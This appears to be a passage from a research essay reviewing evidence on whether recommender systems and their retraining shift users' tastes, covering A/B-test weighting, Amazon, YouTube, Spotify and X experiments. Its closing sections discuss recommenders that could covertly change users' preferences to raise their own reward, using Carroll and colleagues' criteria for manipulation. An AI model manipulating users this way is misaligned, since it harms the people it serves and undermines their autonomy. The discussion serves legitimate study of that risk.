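A company can also keep one log and change how each model learns from it. Si (2024), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, trains an extra model to estimate the probability that a given showing came from the treatment arm. If G is that probability and p is the share of users in treatment, the showing gets a weight of

G/p in training the treatment model, and (1 − G)/(1 − p) in training the control model.

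In the pottery example before any retraining, 100 showings from each arm put 20 pottery videos and 180 others in the log. All 20 pottery showings came from the treatment arm, so each gets a weight of 2 for the treatment model and 0 for the control model. Of the others, 80 came from treatment and 100 from control, so each gets a weight of about 0.89 for the treatment model and 1.11 for the control model. The treatment model then trains on the equivalent of 40 pottery showings and 160 others, the same mix it would produce alone. The control model trains on the equivalent of 200 other showings. Both models use all 180 non-pottery showings, which separate logs would not allow, but the weights can't add new information about pottery.

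The method assumes that the company assigns users at random, that the extra model estimates the probabilities well, and that a user's response depends only on the recorded features of the user and item, not on which arm she is in. The last assumption fails if one version has changed its users' tastes in a way the features don't capture. Si notes that the extra model can also take the response into account, which would allow for a direct effect of the arm.

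Si simulated 100 tests with 1.28 million users each, on a platform that ranks short and long videos by predicted watching behavior. The two arms put different weights on whether users finish a video. The table shows the error in the estimated effect on the share of short videos, in percentage points. The last column comes from separate tests with identical arms, where about 5% of results should be significant by chance.

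| Training during the test | Average error | Spread between tests | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled log | 1.8 | 0.2 | 4% |
| Separate logs | −0.3 | 1.5 | 94% |
| Weighted log | 0.2 | 0.4 | 45% |
| No retraining | 1.1 | 0.1 | 6% |

Weighting removed most of the bias, but the standard significance test often gave false positives. They were less common for the other two outcomes, at about 10% with weighting. The test's formula accounts for variation between users but probably not for chance differences between two separately trained models. The company also has to train two recommendation models and a third model to estimate the weights.

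### Does sharing weaken selection for changing users?

A company that keeps whichever version has better long-run metrics can end up favoring one that changes its users. Training both versions on a shared log should weaken part of that selection. This is an inference, because none of these studies measured users' tastes, and Li and colleagues' model leaves out changes in how users respond.

In the original pottery example, months of promotion might also make treatment users like pottery more. If that adds 0.5 clicks per 100 videos, the true effect of a launch rises from 2.8 to 3.3, and the gap in a shared-log test rises from 0.8 to 1.3. The gap excludes the 2 clicks that come from better-trained models, because both arms benefit from the shared data, but it includes the 0.5 from changed tastes, because those users stay in their arm. Changed tastes therefore make up 15% of the true effect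 but 38% of the measured gap.

Sharing a log between the two arms resembles context swapping, which Krueger and colleagues used so that a learner's influence would benefit its competitors. But context swapping gives a competitor the changed users themselves, while a shared log gives it only their data.

Training both arms on the same data may still change users in the control arm. If the control model learns from those data that people click on pottery, it will show control users more pottery, and their tastes may shift too. The gap between the arms would then shrink even as more users changed, which would reduce the reward for changing users.

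A platform could test this with four randomly assigned groups. One pair of groups would get the promoting version and the ordinary version, with both models learning from a shared log. The other pair would get the same two versions, but with separate logs. Each model in the shared pair would train on a random half of the shared log, so that all four models had similar amounts of data. After several months, the platform would stop retraining and show all four groups the same selection of videos, chosen without using their clicks from the test.

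Showing everyone the same thing, as Google's study of ads blindness did, separates changes in users from changes in what the models recommend. If the inference is right, the two versions in the shared pair would differ less in total clicks during the test than the two in the separate pair. But when everyone saw the same videos, users from the shared pair's promoting version would still click on more pottery than users from its ordinary version. If users of the ordinary version also clicked on more pottery when their model had trained on a shared log than when it had trained on a separate one, the shared log would have spread the change in taste to people not assigned to the promotion.

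## What measurements on live platforms show

No outside researcher can run a test like that one, because it requires control over what each model trains on. Published studies use simpler designs and measure different things. Some measure exposure, which is what a system shows people. Others measure behavior, such as which videos people watch while the system is choosing for them. A few test for tastes that persist without the system's recommendations, and several measure political attitudes, which people also form elsewhere. A change in one need not carry over to the others. Someone may see more news and ignore it, or watch it for a month and go back to cooking videos once the system stops showing it. Any of these changes can also occur without rewarding the system, as the drift caused by a greedy recommender does.

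Even the effect of recommendations on behavior is hard to measure. Analysts who counted clicks on recommendations have concluded that recommenders generate roughly 10–30% of a site's activity. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) explains that such figures are probably too high because they include activity that would have happened anyway. For example, a shopper who comes to Amazon for winter gloves may click on a recommended hat that she would otherwise have searched for.

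How the recommender could respond during a study also matters. Many ranking models take a user's recent history as input, so her recommendations can change within minutes while the model stays the same. Retraining changes the model itself, using data from all users.

### How hard it is to leave a category

Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, tested a claim close to Russell's, that companies profit from predictable users and therefore make it harder for those users to change. He used barrier-to-exit, a measure Rakova and Chowdhury proposed in 2019 to estimate how much effort a user must make to register a changed preference.

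The measure starts from the user's revealed preference for a category, such as thrillers, in a given period:

c = m₁r₁ + m₂r₂ + … ,

where r is the number of stars she gave each book and m, between 0 and 1, is how well the book fits the category. An upper and a lower threshold lie two standard deviations above and below the average of her recent values of c. If c rises above the upper threshold and later falls below the lower one, she has changed her preference. Her barrier-to-exit is the sum of the values of c in between that lie inside the thresholds.

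Suppose the thresholds for thrillers stay at 4 and 12 (in practice they move), and a user's successive values are 13, 9, 8, 10 and 3. Her barrier is 9 + 8 + 10 = 27. If her values had been 13, 9 and 3, her barrier would have been 9.

The data are about 51 million Amazon book ratings by some 15 million users between 1998 and 2018. Among users with more than 20 ratings, Rystrøm found about 51,000 who had changed a preference by this definition, or roughly 0.3% of all users. (The paper gives 0.1%, which doesn't fit its own total.) After adjusting for differences between users, between categories and in how many books people rated, he found that the barrier grew by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over 20 years. For comparison, a user who rated twice as many books during the switch had a barrier about 53% higher.

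Rystrøm acknowledges that Amazon's recommender probably relies more on purchases and browsing than on ratings, that the sample consists of unusually active reviewers, and that there are few observations from the early years. He writes that the study fails to provide a "smoking gun" for manipulation.

The formula counts every rating as a positive number, so even a one-star review of a thriller raises the measured preference for thrillers, and the preference can fall because someone rated fewer books that month. If reviewers gave 10% higher ratings, every barrier would rise by 10%. The measure also leaves out anyone who never gets below the lower threshold, so if a recommender trapped some users completely, the average barrier might even fall. Since the data don't include what Amazon recommended to anyone, the trend can't be attributed to the recommender, let alone its retraining.

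Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tested exit more directly on YouTube in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They had automated accounts replay the viewing histories of real people from a large American panel. In one experiment, a bot watched 30 videos from one of 44 histories heavy in far-right news, then switched to the history of someone who watched mostly moderate sources. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after another 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. When bots first watched 120 videos from a far-right history, far-right videos disappeared just as quickly from the sidebar but more slowly from the homepage.

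This evidence suggests that YouTube's sidebar has a low barrier to exit. But the experiment used bots, which have no tastes, so it measures how quickly the system updates its record of a person and can't show how hard it is for that person to want something else. The experiment also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and the system might react differently to viewing at a normal pace.

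### What users would have watched anyway

In their main experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested whether YouTube's recommendations are more partisan than the videos people choose. For each of 125 real people's watch histories, four bots watched the same 60 videos from the history. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in that history. Each of the other three followed a different rule, choosing the top video in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar, or a random one from the homepage.

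The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person, and the gap was widest for heavy viewers of far-right content. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003 on a partisanship scale with a standard deviation of 0.08, so thirty such videos would widen it by roughly one standard deviation. The researchers conclude that viewing mostly reflects people's own preferences and that the recommender plays, "if anything, a moderating role".

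This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube in 2023 would carry a passive viewer toward extremes. It is weaker evidence about how recommendations affect people who choose among them. If three of the 30 videos in a sidebar are far-right, a bot choosing at random picks one of them 10% of the time, while a fan might pick one every time. The method also counts whatever the real person watched as her own preference, even if years of recommendations had shaped it. And YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce viewing of borderline content, so the result can't be extended to the earlier system.

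In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues studied users of MovieLens, which bases its recommendations on their ratings. According to Rystrøm, they found that the content became slightly less diverse over time, but that it narrowed less for users who followed the recommendations than for those who ignored them. The feedback loop was running throughout, but users chose whether to follow the recommendations, and those who did may differ from those who didn't.

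Random assignment removes that problem. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports a two-week experiment on 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never streamed a podcast there. Everyone saw a shelf of ten podcasts. For the treatment group, a neural network chose the podcasts based on each person's music listening. The control group saw the podcasts most popular among people of the same age, gender and country.

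Personalization increased podcast streams by 28.9%, from a low base of about 0.08 per user. Nearly all of the gain came from people who would otherwise have streamed nothing. To measure diversity, the researchers used Shannon entropy,

−(s₁ ln s₁ + s₂ ln s₂ + …),

where each s is a category's share of a person's listening. Someone who listens to one category scores 0, and an even split between two scores 0.69. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower in the treatment group, while listeners' tastes in categories differed from one another by 6.0% more.

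Personalization also changed who became a listener, so the 11.5% drop combines that change with the recommendations' effect on what people streamed. The researchers therefore estimated the effect on people who would have streamed something in either group, and found a similar drop. Some of it could still come from how Spotify labels podcasts, since a show with several category tags makes a person's listening look more diverse than a show with one.

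The control group in this experiment received popularity rankings, which homogenized users most in the Princeton simulation too. That may be why the experiment seems to contradict the simulation's finding that recommenders make people more alike. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* notes that online experiments on diversity often conflict, and the choice of baseline may also help explain this. An experiment by Lee and Hosanagar, which Holtz and colleagues discuss, found the opposite pattern, with individual diversity staying the same or rising and overall diversity falling.

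The Spotify result most relevant to taste concerns streams that began outside the home screen, where the experiment had made no changes. These streams rose by 10.5%, and their diversity fell by 3.3%. Holtz and colleagues take this as a sign that personalized recommendations may affect preferences. At least part of the effect has a simpler explanation. Spotify hid the shelf as soon as a user streamed or followed any podcast, so users who liked the first episode had to find the second another way, such as through search or their library. That would be a new habit, but it wouldn't necessarily mean their tastes had changed.

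Spotify chose both sets of podcasts from data collected before the test and did not update them, so the experiment measures one round of recommendations with no feedback loop.

### Changing the recommendations on YouTube

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a site the researchers built to look like YouTube. Two of the researchers, Allison Chaney and Brandon Stewart, also worked on the Princeton simulation. In the first three experiments, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. In the balanced version, two recommendations took the same side as the last video and two took the other side. In the slanted version, three took the same side as the last video.

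Under the slanted version, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than under the balanced version, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Random clicking would have produced much the same change. At the first choice, a random clicker using the slanted version has a 75% chance of picking a video on the same side as the first video. The chance falls to 62.5%, 56% and 53% at the next three choices, because each change of side also changes the next set of recommendations. The average is about 62%, compared with 50% under the balanced version, so a recommender can shift viewing by about 12 points without changing what anyone wants.

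Attitudes barely changed. On a policy scale from 0 to 1, two effects were significant, 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among some moderates, both in the same experiment. The tests could reliably detect effects of about 0.02 to 0.04. Moderates' opinions did respond to whether their first video was liberal or conservative, so the null results don't mean that attitudes couldn't change in this setting. The experiments were limited by time, since participants watched for an average of 23 minutes. The researchers had also collected the recommendations from YouTube beforehand, so nothing a participant did could influence any model.

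In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) ran a longer experiment on the real site. They asked 2,142 frequent users to install a browser extension for four weeks and analyzed the 1,188 who watched enough videos. During the second and third weeks, the extension played a news video every ten minutes in a hidden tab for one group, so YouTube recorded an interest in news that the person hadn't shown. Another group saw banners about the benefits of following the news, and a control group saw no change.

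The banners had no detectable effect. The hidden videos had a large one:

| Share that was news, in the hidden-video group | Week before | Two weeks during | Week after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 7.9% | 16.4% | 19.0% |
| Videos watched | 4.5% | 18.7% | 8.7% |

In the final week, this group still watched more news than the control group. They may have acquired a taste for news, or they may have been responding to recommendations, since YouTube's record of these users still contained the planted videos and the site was still recommending news to them. Their news viewing also fell by half while recommendations stayed high, which would be unexpected if the taste were lasting, although for most participants that week included Christmas or New Year. A final comparison like the one in Google's study of ads blindness would have separated a change in taste from the effect of continued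 recommendations.

Yu and colleagues also estimated the feedback loop itself, which is rare outside simulations. When the share of news in a person's recommendations rose by one point, the share in their viewing rose by 0.16 points the next day. A one-point rise in the share of news they viewed raised the share in their recommendations by only 0.02 points. A 10-point increase in recommended news would therefore raise news viewing by 1.6 points, which would then raise recommended news by about 0.03 points. The researchers describe the loop as reinforcing, but by these estimates one cycle adds very little. The estimates cover one day at a time, so they could miss effects that build up over weeks.

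The extra news had no detectable effect on political participation, the accuracy of people's beliefs, polarization or support for democratic norms. The researchers acknowledge that two weeks may be too short for such effects.

### Political feeds on Facebook, Instagram and X

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feed of some Facebook and Instagram users with a chronological one. Those users used the platforms less and saw quite different political content, but the researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes.

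Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, give a reason to be careful with that result. Turning an algorithm off may fail to undo what it did when it was first turned on. In the summer of 2023, without help from X, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment could test both directions. The table gives the change in percentage points relative to people who kept their old feed:

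| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Every effect in the middle column is statistically significant, and none in the last column is. On an index of all the policy and news questions, switching the algorithm on shifted people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. Party identification and dislike of the other party didn't change. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the authors works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift more quickly than deeper political identities.

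The researchers found that X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted those of traditional media. It also led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. This could explain the asymmetry, since a chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user already follows. Part of this lasting effect is stored in the account's follow list rather than in the person. Someone may keep seeing an activist's posts only because she hasn't unfollowed him.

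The asymmetry may also reflect who began on the chronological feed. X assigned everyone the algorithmic feed by default, so most of these people had chosen the chronological feed, and they may respond differently from other users. Many of them had probably used the algorithmic feed before, in which case the experiment didn't capture their first exposure to it. The difference between the two directions is more than twice its standard error for policy priorities, but for views on the Trump investigations it could be chance.

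Moving only certain posts within a feed had an effect that switching between feeds did not. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a language model to identify posts on X that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility toward the other party, then moved them up or down in the feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days. This changed how people felt about the other party, and greater exposure also made them angrier and sadder right away. The experiment shows that the order of a feed can affect users' feelings, but not that X's own ranking had been shifting them in either direction.

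### Why these results neither clear the loop nor implicate it

Some of these studies let the recommender react to participants, but none compared a system that retrains with one that doesn't.

| Study | What differed between groups | Could the recommender react to changed behavior? |
|---|---|---|
| Rystrøm | Nothing; a trend over 20 years | Yes, but the data don't show how |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | How bots chose videos | Yes, through each bot's history |
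| MovieLens, 2014 | Whether users followed recommendations, by their own choice | Yes, through their ratings |
| Holtz and colleagues | Personalized or popular podcasts | No, the lists were fixed |
| Liu and colleagues | Slanted or balanced recommendations | No, the researchers had collected them in advance |
| Yu and colleagues | Planted news videos or banners | Yes, through each user's history |
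| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Algorithmic or chronological feed | Only in the algorithmic group |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithmic or chronological feed | Only in the algorithmic group |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Order of posts within X's feed | X's system still chose the posts, and the researchers reordered them |

The participants could hardly have influenced the model, even where the platform retrained it during the experiment. YouTube has about 1.7 billion visitors a month, so Yu and colleagues' participants were fewer than one in a million. Their histories changed their own recommendations, but the model's parameters continued to reflect everybody else's clicks. A small outside experiment can therefore measure personalization but not retraining.

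A null result doesn't rule out the loop, for the same reason. A person who spends seven weeks on a chronological feed still reads posts by people who write for the algorithm, and her friends still get their news from the algorithmic feed. If the loop has changed what people post across the whole platform, the change affects both groups, and comparing them won't reveal it. Slow changes are also hard to detect, as in the version of the coin example where users respond gradually.

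A positive result doesn't show that retraining caused the effect either. If X had stopped retraining its model on the first day of the experiment, the model would presumably have kept promoting conservative posts, and people would still have followed activists.

### Lasting influence or users' own choices

Someone who believes that production systems shift preferences can cite the experiment on X, in which seven weeks of algorithmic ranking changed political opinions, which people also form elsewhere. They can also cite the Spotify spillover and an experiment on a news site, cited by Holtz and colleagues, in which personalization narrowed what people read even in sections that weren't personalized. These experiments were short, while people use such systems for years. If a few weeks can measurably change political opinions, tastes in music or video might change more, because people form them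 largely on the platforms.

The opposing case is that users mostly get what they look for. Before the intervention by Yu and colleagues, the political videos that YouTube recommended to conservatives had an average slant of 0.25, where 0 is neutral, but the ones they watched averaged 0.56. For very conservative users, the figures were 0.35 and 0.59. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite studies that followed real users for many months and found that, on average, their consumption of radical videos did not rise over time or during a session. It also correlated with what they read elsewhere on the web. When the right-wing network Parler shut down, its users found similar material on other sites.

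The gap between recommended and watched videos shows that users have strong tastes now, but not whether earlier recommendations helped form them. The flat trend is more informative because it counts against interests that keep growing for as long as someone uses the system, as in the DeepMind model. It would fit a change that happened soon after people joined and then leveled off, which the X experiment also suggests. Researchers could look for such a change by following new users from their first day, ideally randomly assigning some of them to a feed that doesn't learn from them.

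Nearly all the evidence on lasting effects concerns politics, perhaps because that is what worries people. Politics is an awkward subject for studying the feedback loop, since most people watch little political content. In the control group of the YouTube experiment, news made up about 4% of the videos watched.

### When influence counts as manipulation

Suppose a study did find a lasting change in taste. It would still not show that the system had manipulated anyone. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, discuss four criteria that definitions of manipulation use:

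- **Incentive.** Changing the person increases the system's reward in training. In a diagram of causes, there is a path from the system's action to its reward that runs through the person's beliefs, tastes or behavior.
- **Intent.** The system acts on the incentive reliably and not by accident, as if it were planning. This implies nothing about consciousness.
- **Covertness.** The person doesn't know how the system is trying to change her. If she knew and agreed, it would be persuasion.
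- **Harm.** She ends up worse off than she would otherwise have been.

The greedy recommender in the two-topic example strengthens a user's taste for topic A. She probably doesn't notice, so it may meet the covertness criterion, but it has no incentive in this sense and doesn't plan. Whether she is harmed depends on what her tastes would have been otherwise, which again raises the problem of choosing a neutral baseline. A long-horizon system that showed her topic B in order to collect later clicks would also meet the first two criteria.

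From outside, a long-horizon system can look the same as a recommender that overestimates the immediate click rate. One way to tell them apart would be to change the effect of the system's actions and see whether it adapts. If seeing topic B no longer made people like it more, the long-horizon system would switch to A once it had learned this, whereas a recommender that showed B because it overestimated the immediate click rate would keep showing it. But only the company could run such a test, and Carroll and colleagues point out that it has little reason to, since evidence of manipulation would damage its reputation. Platforms also keep their models secret to stop people from gaming them. When Twitter published parts of its ranking code in 2023, it left out the trained model's parameters. The parameters would have shown what the system predicts, but not how its users had changed.

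Carroll and colleagues see some evidence that live systems have learned to exploit users in a single step. Platforms have had to add explicit rules against clickbait and angry posts, which suggests their models had been promoting them. But supply and demand could produce the same pattern. For longer horizons, Carroll and colleagues repeat the concern about outer loops but cite no platform where anyone has observed the effect.

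### What access to data could add

Outside researchers can also request unpublished data from the largest platforms under Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, if they are approved and are studying systemic risks. The detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. None of the experiments described here used this route. The researchers collected their data before the rules took effect, by working inside the company, cooperating with it, or using bots, browser extensions and surveys.

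To study the feedback loop, researchers would need to know what each user clicked, what else the system showed her, and which version of the model chose those items. They would also need to know when the company retrained each version and on what data. With the results of past A/B tests, they could check whether the versions that companies kept were the ones that had changed users most. But the law gives researchers access to data, not control of the recommender, so they could compare a frozen model with a retrained one only if the company had already tried both on its users.
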